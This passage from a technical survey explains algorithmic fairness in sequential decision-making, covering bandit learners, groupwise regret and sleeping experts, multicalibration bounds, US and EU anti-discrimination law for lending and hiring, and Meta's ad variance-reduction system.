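- For any given problem, the greedy learner's regret is within logarithmic factors and factors of $1/\rho$ of what any other algorithm achieves, averaged over the unknown rewards.
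- With some further assumptions, this regret grows no faster than about $T^{1/3}$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ in earlier work. For a million people that means 100 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.
- Minority regret comes similarly close to the better of two results, with the majority present and without it, so the harmful externality all but disappears.

These are strong conditions for a lender. In the model, the learner learns something from every choice because the noise affects every option, whereas a lender learns nothing about repayment from a refusal. The result also requires the relation between features and rewards to be the same for both groups, so that data about the majority are informative about the minority.

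A fairness rule can create some of the variety itself. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires that people with similar features have similar chances of each decision, and doesn't use group membership. A lender that follows this rule has to randomize near its approval threshold, rather than approve everyone just above it and refuse everyone just below, so it sees outcomes on both sides. One of the paper's two algorithms is greedy and relies on this randomness to explore.

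The rule makes learning harder because the learner has to work out how best to randomize all along the boundary between approval and refusal. With four or more features, this takes longer than learning the rewards. Regret against the best policy that obeys the rule grows like $T^{(d-2)/(d-1)}$, where $T$ is the number of people and $d$ is the number of features. For one version of the rule, provably no algorithm can do better. Ignoring constants, regret over a million people is 10,000 with four features and about 215,000 with ten.

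### Separate models can shut a minority out

Variety is less reliable when the learner fits a separate model to each group. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) studies firms that each hire one worker from a pool of candidates and share their records of past hires. The firms aren't prejudiced, and each hires the candidate with the highest predicted skill. They know that a reference letter or an exam score can mean different things in different groups, so they estimate separately for each group how these relate to skill. The firms don't know that the groups in the model are identical.

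If every pool contains one candidate from each group, the firms' mistakes correct themselves. Even when firms underestimate the minority, the majority candidate is sometimes weak enough that they hire the minority candidate and get new data. Total regret over $N$ hires grows only like $\sqrt{N}$.

If the minority candidate competes with many majority candidates, at least one majority candidate nearly always looks strong. Komiyama and Noda prove that if each pool has more than $\log_2 N$ majority candidates, where $N$ is the number of hires, there is a substantial probability that no firm ever hires a minority candidate after an initial trial period. This probability can fall as $N$ grows, but only very slowly. They call this a small imbalance, though for a million hires it means at least 20 majority candidates in each pool. If minority hiring stops, the firms miss the best candidate in about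 5% of rounds, so the discrimination also costs them money.

One remedy is to subsidize hiring from groups about which the firms know little. The subsidy equals the gap between an optimistic estimate of the candidate's skill and the ordinary estimate, so it shrinks as data accumulate. Its total cost grows like $\sqrt{N}$. If the subsidy ends once the firms have enough data to keep learning from the natural variety among candidates, regret still grows only like $\sqrt{N}$, but the total cost barely grows with $N$.

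Komiyama and Noda also consider the Rooney Rule, an American football policy that requires teams to interview at least one minority candidate for senior jobs. An interview can reveal skill that the firms' model missed. But the rule can take an interview away from a better majority candidate, so Komiyama and Noda favor using it only temporarily. Both remedies require the firms to know each candidate's group, and so does the separate modelling that causes the problem.

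### Who pays for exploration?

When two groups can learn from each other's experience, the way of exploring that loses the least benefit overall may place the whole loss on one group. Baek and Farias give an abstract example that could describe a clinic with three drugs. Patients in group A can take drug 1 or drug 2, and patients in group B can take drug 1 or drug 3. Suppose the clinic knows that the average benefit is 0.6 for drug 2 and 0.7 for drug 3, but doesn't know that it is only 0.4 for drug 1.

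Each test of drug 1 costs a patient in group A 0.2 and a patient in group B 0.3. Group A also needs more tests, because it is harder to tell 0.4 from 0.6 than from 0.7. With standard random variation in the results, Baek and Farias's formulas give these costs over a long run, in multiples of $\ln T$:

| | Cost to group A | Cost to group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 10 | 6.7 | 16.7 |
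| Lowest total cost | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 7.8 | 3.3 | 11.1 |

Total regret is lowest when group A, whose best option is worse than group B's, does all the testing. Group B then learns from those tests without doing any itself, while group A gains nothing from the arrangement. Baek and Farias prove that this happens under every policy that minimizes total regret in the long run, as long as one group's best option is worse than every other group's.

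A standard optimistic algorithm produces this result without being designed to. It gives drug 1 to a patient in group A whenever its optimistic estimate for the drug rises above 0.6. Each test lowers the estimate again, so it rarely reaches 0.7, the level at which the algorithm would give the drug to a patient in group B.

The Nash bargaining solution, which economists use to divide the gains from cooperation, maximizes the product of the groups' reductions in regret compared with learning alone. Here group A's regret falls by 2.2 and group B's by 3.3, and total regret is 11% above the minimum. Every test in group B spares group A one, so this isn't levelling down. Baek and Farias give an algorithm that achieves this division by tracking how much each group has tested each option. In a case study with real dosing data for the blood thinner warfarin, the algorithm spread the reductions more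 evenly across race and age groups, and total regret rose only slightly.

Group A still loses more than twice as much as group B. The bargaining solution starts from how each group would fare alone, so a group with worse options begins at a disadvantage that the bargain only partly offsets.

### Learning from old records

Some learners can't experiment and have to rely on records of past decisions. Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, used about 320,000 such records to choose when to remind patients to pick up their prescriptions. The learner could use each patient's sex along with other features. The table shows the share of patients who responded according to the records, and the estimated share under two new policies:

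| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing practice | 73% | 69% | 4 points |
| Policy that maximizes the overall rate | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Policy with a limit on the gap | 79% | 75% | 4 points |

Knowing each person's group didn't prevent the gap from widening when the learner optimized only the overall rate. To limit the gap, the method gives more weight to results for the group that is doing worse and less to the other's. The limit lowered women's result by about 1 point and raised men's by about 2, and both groups still did better than before. Guo and colleagues warn that a group's weight could become negative, and the method would then be optimizing for harm to that group.

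Guo and colleagues' estimates for the new policies depend on the questionable assumption that the reminder times can be treated as random. In the records, every reminder went out as soon as the medicine was ready. If patients whose medicine is ready in the evening differ from the rest in ways the data don't capture, the estimated benefit of an evening reminder could be wrong.

### Decisions that change a group's later outcomes

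A loan can also change the borrower's prospects. Liu and colleagues showed in 2018 that repeatedly enforcing demographic parity or equal opportunity can widen the gap between groups, sometimes more than maximizing profit would. Suppose a repaid loan raises a borrower's credit score by 10 points, a default lowers it by 20, and the lender breaks even at a 70% chance of repayment. Loans to people with a chance between 67% and 70% lose money but raise scores on average, while loans to people below 67% lose money and lower scores. If a lender equalizes approval rates by going below 67% for the poorer group, the extra loans pull that group's average score down. Jabbari and Wang (2026) build on this work in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, where they measure fairness by the gap in average scores. They prove that closing the gap in a single round can cost the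 lender nearly all its profit, even when the groups start with almost identical scores. Over many rounds, the lender can instead approve everyone whose score it expects to rise, including those on whom it expects a small loss. Under assumptions that include a maximum score, this policy narrows the gap and eventually costs almost nothing, because most of these borrowers end up near the maximum and repay reliably. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, it also earned more than a policy that maximized immediate profit. It applies the same rule to both groups, so the lender doesn't need to know which group a borrower belongs to.

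## What if people belong to several groups at once?

If a lender runs one copy of its algorithm for women and another for people over 60, it has to decide which copy to follow when a woman over 60 applies. It could instead run a separate copy for every combination of groups. But Ling and Ziani (2026), in *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups*, point out that $G$ overlapping groups can have up to $2^G$ intersections, and that the rare ones provide little data even when every group is large.

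Suppose a lender records ten yes-or-no attributes for a million applicants. That makes 20 groups (men, women, people over 60, and so on) and 1,024 intersections, with about 980 people in each if they are evenly spread. With 10 predictors, a single copy for the 500,000 women would have a regret of at most about $\sqrt{500{,}000 \times \ln 10}$, or 1,070 errors (0.2% of decisions), ignoring constants. With 512 copies, one for each intersection that contains women, the limits add up to about 24,000 errors, or 5%. These are only upper limits, but *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) proves that on fixed data, fitting each intersection separately can actually do badly when there are many groups.

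Ignoring the groups can also do harm. In an example adapted from Ling and Ziani, a website recommends one item to each visitor. Two thirds of visitors like only the first item and the rest like only the second. A group-unaware website can recommend an item they like to at most two thirds of visitors, no matter how long it learns, while a group-aware one can do so for all of them.

### Predicting each group well

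Blum and Lykouris developed a method for overlapping groups after moving away from equal error rates as a goal. They call a rule unfair to a group if another available rule does much better on that group's members. The rules can come from the lender, outsiders, or someone who represents the group. The learner aims for low groupwise regret for every group at once, and each group can have a different best rule. If the regret per member approaches zero, no group would gain in the long run by leaving and setting up its own lender with the same rules.

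Besides medicine, Blum and Lykouris have in mind cases such as an honours class, where an unqualified student who gets in may end up with a worse academic record.

### One applicant, two groups

For two disjoint groups, separate copies already achieve low groupwise regret. For overlapping groups, Blum and Lykouris use sleeping experts, a technique from the 1990s for combining rules that apply only some of the time. Each "expert" is a pair made up of a predictor and a group. It is awake when the applicant belongs to the group and asleep otherwise. A round has four steps:

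1. The learner sees which groups the applicant belongs to, and so which pairs are awake.
2. It gives each awake pair a probability based on the pair's lead, which is the number of errors the learner would have avoided by always following that predictor on that group.
3. It follows one of the awake pairs and sees the outcome.
4. It adds its own expected loss, minus the predictor's loss, to the lead of each awake pair. The leads of sleeping pairs stay the same.

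Suppose a lender has an income rule and a history rule, and a woman over 60 applies. The table counts past errors only in rounds where the two rules disagreed, since the other rounds don't affect the leads:

| Pair | Predictor's errors | Learner's expected errors on the same people | Lead | Probability now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income rule, women | 25 | 31 | +6 | 54% |
| History rule, women | 35 | 31 | −4 | 0% |
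| Income rule, over 60 | 24 | 20 | −4 | 0% |
| History rule, over 60 | 16 | 20 | +4 | 46% |

The probabilities come from AdaNormalHedge, the algorithm that Blum and Lykouris consider probably the most effective for this purpose. It gives a pair with lead $R$ a weight of

$$\tfrac12\big[\Phi(R+1,\,C+1)-\Phi(R-1,\,C+1)\big], \qquad \Phi(R,C)=\exp\!\left(\frac{\max(0,R)^2}{3C}\right),$$

where $C$ is the sum of all past changes in the lead, ignoring their signs (30 for the women's pairs here and 20 for the others).

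The income rule has done better for women and the history rule has done better for people over 60, so for a woman over 60 the learner divides its probability almost evenly between the two. If the income rule is wrong and the history rule is right, the learner's expected loss is 0.54. The income rule's lead over the learner among women then falls from 6 to 5.54, and the history rule's lead among people over 60 rises from 4 to 4.54. If a 30-year-old woman applies next, only the women's pairs are awake, so the learner follows the income rule.

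No pair can build up a large lead over the learner, because the learner follows a pair more often as its lead grows, and a pair can't gain on a learner that always follows it. For a group with $n$ members, the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{n \ln N}$, where $N$ is the number of pairs. The example with ten attributes has 210 pairs, since 10 predictors are paired with each of the 20 groups and with the whole population. The limit on regret for the 500,000 women is about 1,600 errors, ignoring constants, compared with 24,000 for separate copies.

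One advantage of separate copies is that they compete with the best predictor in every intersection, not just in every group. If women over 60 need a different rule from both younger women and older men, sleeping experts may never find it. Ling and Ziani saw this trade-off in simulations based on book and board-game ratings. Methods that pooled data by group tended to do better when people's tastes followed those of their groups, while separate learners did better when intersections within a group preferred different items.

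### Two groups that no single rule can serve

The result for sleeping experts applies to a group's total errors. Blum and Lykouris prove that it can't extend to the plain average of a group's false positive and false negative rates. That average is one minus balanced accuracy, a common measure when positive outcomes are rare.

Their example has two groups that share 20% of their members. With 1,000 people in each group, the numbers are:

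| | Only in A | In both | Only in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 100 | 0 |
| Would default | 0 | 100 | 800 |

The 200 people in both groups look identical to the lender. It can handle everyone else perfectly, so the only question is what to do with these 200:

| Decision for the 200 | Average of the two rates, A | Average of the two rates, B | Error rate, A | Error rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
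| Refuse all | 5.6% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Approve all | 50% | 5.6% | 10% | 10% |
| Toss a coin for each | 27.8% | 27.8% | 10% | 10% |

Refusing all 200 people works well for group A, because it wrongly refuses only 100 of the group's 900 creditworthy members. But those 100 are the only creditworthy people in group B, so B's false negative rate is 100%. Whatever the lender does, the two groups' averages add up to at least 55.6%, so at least one group must have an average of 27.8% or more, five times the average under its own best rule.

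Seeing the group labels doesn't help, since all 200 people have the same labels. More data and a harmless order of arrival don't help either, because the conflict exists even when the lender knows all the proportions in advance.

Total error avoids the conflict because a mistake about a shared member counts equally in groups of the same size. Wrongly approving one of the 200 raises the error rate by 0.1 percentage points in both groups. But it raises the false positive rate by 1 point in group A, which has 100 defaulters, and by 0.11 points in group B, which has 900. Which mistakes are most important to avoid therefore depends on the group. More generally, sleeping experts work for any loss that depends on the person and the decision but not on the group, such as the lender's loss in dollars.

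Groupwise regret can be low even when the harm is serious, as in the run behind Theorem 2. A lender that refuses all 200 applicants has no regret in either group.

### When the lender doesn't see what refused applicants would have done

Blum and Lykouris also adapt their method to a lender that learns outcomes only for the loans it makes. In their model, the learner decides before each prediction whether to learn the outcome, and choosing to do so counts as one error. A lender does this by approving the applicant regardless of what the rules advise.

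In the simplest version with sleeping experts, the learner divides the run into phases and buys the outcome of one random person in each. For a million applicants, that is 10,000 phases of 100 people, so about 1% of applicants receive a test loan. They also analyze separate copies that explore within each intersection, and sleeping experts with phases that end once some group has had enough arrivals. For a group of $n$ people among $T$, with $G$ groups, the limits on regret are as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms:

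| Method | Limit | $n$ = 10,000, $T$ = 1 million, $G$ = 2 | Same, $G$ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy for each intersection | $2^{G/3}\, n^{2/3}$ | 740 | 4,700 |
| Sleeping experts, equal phases | $T^{1/6}\, n^{1/2}$ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sleeping experts, phases based on group counts | $G\, n^{3/4}$ | 2,000 | 10,000 (no useful guarantee) |

Separate copies are best with two groups, and sleeping experts with equal phases are best with ten. The limit for equal phases depends on the total population, which is a drawback for small groups. Phases based on group counts remove that dependence, but with ten groups and $n$ = 10,000, their limit is lower than that of equal phases only when more than a trillion people arrive. Blum and Lykouris argue that no method in this model can do better than order $n^{2/3}$, about 460 here, and leave open whether an efficient method can achieve that order.

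### Why a group might hide a good rule

If groups supply their own rules, they might do better by withholding some. Blum and Lykouris show that this can happen with AdaNormalHedge, and that similar algorithms have the same weakness.

In a lending version of their example, 10,000 applicants alternate between the countryside and the city. The lender has three rules:

- The city rule is always right about city applicants and always wrong about rural ones.
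- The national rule errs on 20% of applicants everywhere.
- The rural rule errs on 20% of rural applicants and applies only to them.

Suppose someone represents the interests of all applicants and can decide whether to submit the national rule. Without it, the learner soon uses the rural rule in the countryside and the city rule in the city, and makes about 1,000 errors in total. With it, the learner has to choose between the city rule and the national rule for city applicants. It compares their errors on all applicants, and the city rule has made many errors on rural ones. The learner therefore follows the national rule at least half the time in the city, which adds at least 500 errors.

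The learner still meets its guarantee, because the best single rule for all applicants is the national rule, with 2,000 errors. But each pair has only one score for its whole group, so a rule that is excellent for part of the group can score worse than a mediocre one.

Running a separate copy of multiplicative weights for every intersection of groups removes the incentive to hide rules. As in Theorem 3, each copy does almost as well as its best rule and never better, so taking away a rule can't improve its result by much. But the number of copies again grows exponentially, and Blum and Lykouris ask whether an efficient algorithm could have both low groupwise regret and no incentive to hide rules.

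### Too many rules to list

Sleeping experts keep a score for every pair of predictor and group, which is impossible if the predictors are, say, all linear formulas for a patient's medical costs. Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2023), in *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret*, solve this by giving each group its own ordinary learner, trained on all the group's members. AdaNormalHedge then chooses among the learners for the groups that the current person belongs to. A group's regret is at most the regret of its own learner plus a term of order $\sqrt{n \ln G}$. The running time is proportional to the number of groups, and the algorithm doesn't have to list the predictors.

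They tested the method on 100,000 simulated people, each with a shape and a color. Every shape and every color had its own linear formula, and a person's outcome was the average of the two that applied. The table compares the method with a single linear learner for everyone. Regret here is squared error above that of the best linear formula for the group:

| Group | Members | Best formula's error | Regret, single learner | Regret, one learner per group |
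|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 49,857 | 23.6 | 15.3 | 0.7 |
| Square | 30,044 | 14.1 | 15.4 | 0.6 |
| Triangle | 20,099 | 9.4 | 12.1 | 0.8 |
| Green | 59,985 | 38.8 | 10.0 | −14.1 |
| Red | 40,015 | 26.4 | 14.8 | −1.8 |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 89.2 | 0.8 | −39.9 |

The single learner has almost no regret on the whole population but a large regret in every group. Its error on triangles is more than twice the best formula's. The new method cuts total error by 45%. Some of its regrets are negative because it can use different formulas for green circles and green squares, while its regret on green people is measured against a single formula for all of them. The results were similar when all the red people arrived before the green ones.

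Both methods had the group labels as inputs, so having the labels doesn't by itself explain the improvement. The single learner could use a label only to raise or lower its forecasts for that group by a fixed amount, while the new method could learn a different formula for each group.

The simulation was built to reward this flexibility, but the gains on real data varied. For medical costs, the best formula's error was about 4.1 in a typical group, and the new method's error was about 1.9 lower than the single learner's. For incomes in the Adult census data, the best formula's error was 568, and the new method's error was only 14 lower than the single learner's. Acharya and colleagues found that the best formulas for different groups in the Adult data were fairly similar, which leaves little to gain from separate ones.

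### How accuracy depends on group size

Several papers from 2026 study the same goal on fixed data, where people are drawn at random from one distribution and the learner produces one final rule. In general, the error in a group of $n$ people exceeds that of the group's best predictor by order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Sleeping experts achieve the same rate in the sequential setting, where regret of order $\sqrt{n}$ means order $1/\sqrt{n}$ per person.

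Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026) show in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* that the excess falls much faster, roughly like $1/n$, if every group has a predictor that never errs on it. This holds even for some infinite collections of groups. The direct method is to look for a rule that fits all the data and agrees with some available predictor on each group, but they prove this search is NP-hard, so probably no fast algorithm can do it in general. They instead suggest training one predictor per group and combining the predictors with sleeping experts.

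Perfect predictors of human behaviour are rare, but Sun and colleagues obtain the $1/n$ rate under weaker conditions. One is that the group's best predictor beats every other by a fixed margin in each intersection within the group. They prove that if the margin holds only on average across the group, no learner can guarantee a rate faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. Their method doesn't require knowing which groups meet the condition, and it gives the remaining groups the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate.

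*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives a method for classes of groups and predictors too large to list. The method relies on a routine that finds the best-fitting combination of a group and a predictor. It needs about as little data as any method can, but its guarantee is weak for minorities because it weights each group's excess error by the group's share of the population. If each person belongs to a limited number of groups and the learner can list them, another version restores the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate and needs only a routine that finds the best-fitting predictor.

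For a dataset of a million people, ignoring constants and the number of groups and predictors, the excess errors in percentage points are roughly:

| Result | Group of 10,000 | Group of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| General case, groups and predictors listed | 1 | 3.2 |
| Sun and colleagues' condition, or a perfect predictor for each group | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Okoroafor, classes too large to list | 10 | 100 (no guarantee) |
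| Okoroafor, few groups per person | 1 | 3.2 |

Large classes are even harder to handle when the sequence is fully adversarial. Okoroafor cites a proof by Hazan and Koren that, in this setting, a learner with such a routine can still need time on the order of the square root of the number of predictors.

### Calibration for every group

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many groups that may overlap. Suppose a lender forecasts an 80% chance of repayment for each of 200 applicants, and 160 of them repay. The forecasts are calibrated overall. But if 90 of the 100 women and 70 of the 100 men repay, the forecasts are 10 percentage points too low for women and 10 points too high for men.

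The multicalibration error is the calibration error of the worst-served group, as a total instead of an average per member. If $p_t$ is the forecast for person $t$, $y_t$ is the outcome and $g_t$ is 1 for members of group $g$ and 0 for everyone else, it equals

$$\max_g \sum_v \Big|\sum_{t\,:\,p_t=v} g_t\,(p_t-y_t)\Big| .$$

Known algorithms keep this error to about $T^{2/3}$ against any adversary, even with very many groups. The same exponent appears for a learner that knows each person's true chance of repaying and rounds it to one of $m$ values. Rounding adds an error of up to $T/m$. Chance variation adds about $\sqrt{T/m}$ for each value, or $\sqrt{mT}$ in total. The two are equal when $m = T^{1/3}$, which makes each about $T^{2/3}$. With a million people and 100 forecast values, each source adds an error of about 10,000, or 1% of the number of people.

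*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no algorithm can improve on this exponent, even with only three disjoint groups, if membership may depend on the learner's forecast. In the proof, each person's features reveal their true chance, which cycles through about $T^{1/3}$ values between 25% and 75%. The three groups are:

- people whose forecast is well above their true chance,
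- people whose forecast is well below it,
- people whose forecast is close to it.

A learner that always forecasts the true chance has an error of order $T^{2/3}$ in the last group, from random variation alone. In ordinary calibration, it can reduce such errors by departing slightly from the true chance. If people with a forecast of 60% have repaid too often, the learner can give the same forecast to some people with a true chance of 55%, whose defaults will offset the excess. With the three groups, those people count in a different group, where their errors add up instead of cancelling. However often the learner does this, at least one group has an error of order $T^{2/3}$.

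Ordinary calibration is strictly easier. Dagan and colleagues proved in 2025 that its exponent can be slightly below 2/3, and *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives the first explicit bound, $T^{0.662942288}$. For a million people, this lowers the bound from 10,000 to about 9,500, ignoring constants. The real difference may be much larger, because the best lower bound for ordinary calibration is $T^{0.54389}$, or about 1,800.

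For a learner that sees every group label, the result depends on what counts as a group. If there is a fixed number of labels known before the forecast, such as sex and age, the learner can run a separate calibrated copy for each intersection and keep the exponent of ordinary calibration. It can't do this with the three groups in the proof, even though they are disjoint, because it doesn't know a person's group until it makes the forecast. Knowing more about the person wouldn't help, since the learner in the proof already knows everyone's true chance. The $T^{2/3}$ limit also applies to ordinary labels, apart from logarithmic factors, if the number of groups can grow like $(\log T)^3$.

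The better exponent does not help in practice when there are many intersections. With the ten attributes and a million people, the limits for 1,024 calibrated copies add up to about 98,000, compared with about 17,000 for a single multicalibrated learner. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the copies' total would fall below the single learner's limit only after about $10^{208}$ arrivals.

Most streams are also easier than the worst case. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) uses sleeping experts to build a learner that adapts to the difficulty of the stream. The learner starts with a single forecast value, 50%, and adds finer values only where it has made so many forecasts that rounding causes more error than chance variation does. Each expert detects forecasts that are too high or too low for one group and one range of values, and is active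 only while that range is in use.

Without groups, the learner's calibration error is about $\sqrt{T}$ when outcomes come from one fixed distribution, and about $\sqrt{JT}$ when the repayment rate differs across $J$ periods. For a million people, the error is about 1,000 with one period and 1,400 with two, as in the stream behind Theorem 1. With groups, the error can also stay well below $T^{2/3}$ if people's chances of repaying follow a simple pattern that the group labels can express.

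## When may a live system use group membership, and what happened when one did?

The law may forbid using a person's group membership in a prediction even when the learner has that information. US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that has worse results for one group, without a good enough business reason. EU law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination.

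Using a group-aware learner to correct disparate impact may itself be disparate treatment. If a lender runs separate copies of its algorithm for groups A and B, two people with the same income and credit history can apply on the same day and get different decisions because of their groups. The lender is treating them differently even if its aim is to make its results more equal.

Giving each group its own copy of the learner may also fail by the legal measure, because disparate-impact cases usually start from selection rates, not error rates. A rule of thumb that US agencies adopted for hiring in 1978 treats a group's selection rate as suspect if it is below four fifths of the highest group's. In the idealized run behind Theorem 1, the shared learner approves 25% of group A and 37.5% of group B, a ratio of 67%. Separate copies equalize the error rates but approve 50% of group A and 25% of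 group B, which lowers the ratio to 50%.

### Jobs and credit in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids both disparate treatment and disparate impact in employment. Its text has included a test for disparate impact since 1991. If a hiring practice has unequal results, the employer must show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the employer can lose if it refuses to adopt an alternative with less disparate impact.

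The 1991 amendments also forbid employers to adjust test scores, or use different cutoffs, by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. For employment tests, this rules out group-specific thresholds like those of Hardt and colleagues. Discarding test results can also be unlawful. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than black ones. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, and that an employer may discard results for this reason only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

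In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. But an executive order can't repeal part of Title VII, so workers can still bring disparate impact claims themselves.

Credit law has changed more. Unlike Title VII, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't spell out a disparate-impact test. The test had been in Regulation B, the rules that implement the Act, since 1977, but in April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that removes it, effective July 21. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The CFPB argues that the Act's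 phrase "on the basis of" doesn't refer to the effects of an action.

Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* predicts lawsuits that could take years. The rule also doesn't change the Fair Housing Act or state laws, as KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) points out, so mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims.

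The same rule narrows special purpose credit programs, the main lawful way for a lender to use group membership openly. The Act permits these programs to serve people whom ordinary lending leaves out. For-profit lenders may no longer use certain protected traits to define who qualifies, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* gives race, sex and religion as examples.

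As the CFPB now reads the Act, a group-unaware learner probably doesn't violate it even if it refuses creditworthy people in one group far more often than in another, but a group-aware learner that uses race in its decisions to close that gap probably does.

### Auditing, training and deciding

The legal risk depends on when the lender uses group membership. In an audit, the lender compares results by group after it has made its decisions, so nobody's treatment depends on their group. Audits can still be difficult because Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking for an applicant's race or sex, with exceptions that include mortgages and self-testing.

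The lender can use group data in training to fit or choose a model that then applies one rule to everyone, without taking group membership as an input. This is legally safer than using the group in each decision, but *Ricci* shows that a choice made for racial reasons can itself be open to challenge. Using separate copies or thresholds for each group is the clearest case of disparate treatment, because a person's group then affects the decision about them.

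These categories overlap in a sequential learner because it never stops training, so an audit of Monday's decisions changes Tuesday's. If the learner receives group membership only after predicting, it uses that information only for auditing and training, but its best rule may still infer each person's group from other features.

In the EU, getting the data is an earlier obstacle, because data protection law restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age. The AI Act contained an exception for providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, who need the data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, replaced this exception with a new Article 4a. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the article as a legal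 basis for exceptional use. The law firm DLA Piper explains that providers of high-risk systems may process the data only if it is strictly necessary and they can't achieve the same aim with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.

The European Commission originally proposed opening the exception to providers and deployers of all AI systems, according to the Council of the EU. Europe's data protection authorities supported the aim but warned against lowering the protection of personal data, Mondaq reports. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, lists sensitive data among the areas where the Omnibus "weakens or complicates safeguards".

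Article 4a lets a provider process data but does not permit it to discriminate. A provider could use ethnic origin to discover that its model wrongly rejects too many people from one group, and then retrain the model. Separate thresholds for each ethnic group would still have to comply with EU equality law, which forbids direct discrimination.

### What Meta agreed to change

The best-documented live system that uses group membership to correct its own decisions is in advertising. An advertiser on Facebook or Instagram chooses a target audience, and Meta's algorithms decide which of those people see the ad. In June 2022 the US Department of Justice sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, the department's first algorithmic bias case under that law.

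The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* explains that the complaint alleged both disparate treatment, because Meta's algorithms relied on protected traits, and disparate impact, because they affected groups differently. The two sides settled the day the complaint was filed. Meta denied wrongdoing, paid a penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System. The court approved the settlement without deciding whether the allegations were true.

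The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) with Meta defines the gap that the system has to reduce. An ad's eligible audience consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days. People who saw more ads in that period count for more. If $e_g$ is group $g$'s share of this weighted audience and $d_g$ is its share of the times Meta showed the ad (its impressions), the gap is

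$$\text{variance} = \frac12 \sum_g |e_g - d_g| .$$

Variance here means the share of impressions that would have to move between groups to match the eligible audience, not variance in the statistical sense. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience and receive 40% of the impressions, the variance is 10%.

### Steering an ad while it runs

Ads compete in an automatic auction each time someone is about to see one. Meta's engineers describe how the system intervenes in the auction. As Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explain, it works in a loop:

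1. For each housing ad in the auction, a controller receives a numerical summary of the user's behaviour and a measurement showing which groups the ad has under-served so far.
2. The controller raises the ad's bid, lowers it or leaves it alone. The total bid is the advertiser's bid times a multiplier, plus a score for the user's experience.
3. The ad with the highest total wins, and the user sees it.
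4. After a batch of impressions, the system updates its measurement for the ad.

The multipliers are fixed. Meta set the upward one so that it would bring a housing ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time, and the downward one so that it would send the ad to the bottom about 85% of the time.

An imbalance is easier to correct early. Suppose men and women are equally represented in the eligible audience, but 600 of an ad's first 1,000 impressions go to men. If the ad will run for another 3,000 impressions, the system can balance the total by giving women 53% of them. If only 1,000 impressions remain, it would have to give women 60%.

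The controller doesn't receive the user's sex or race. In training it learns from a score for each whole batch, which is the number of impressions that went to under-served groups minus the number that went to over-served groups. A neural network assigns a value to each user so that the values add up to the batch's score. If the ad has under-served women, the value that fits best on average is

$$P(\text{woman} \mid \text{behaviour}) - P(\text{man} \mid \text{behaviour}),$$

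and the controller raises the bid when this is positive. Timmaraju and colleagues don't describe it this way, but it follows from their formulas. The system uses recorded sex and estimated race to audit and train, and in effect uses a guess about the group to decide. A separate controller handles race, and the bid goes up only if both controllers vote for it.

In a two-week test on live ads, the version that could both raise and lower bids reduced the share of ads with a variance above 10% by 76% for gender and 54% for race. The version that could only raise bids reduced that share by 54% for gender and 30% for race.

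### Estimating race without recording it

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but has no record of their race. It uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a standard method that combines census data on surnames and places:

$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname, area}) \;\propto\; P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{area} \mid \text{race}).$$

Suppose half the people with a user's surname are Black and half are white, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in the user's ZIP code. The method then gives a 75% chance that the user is Black.

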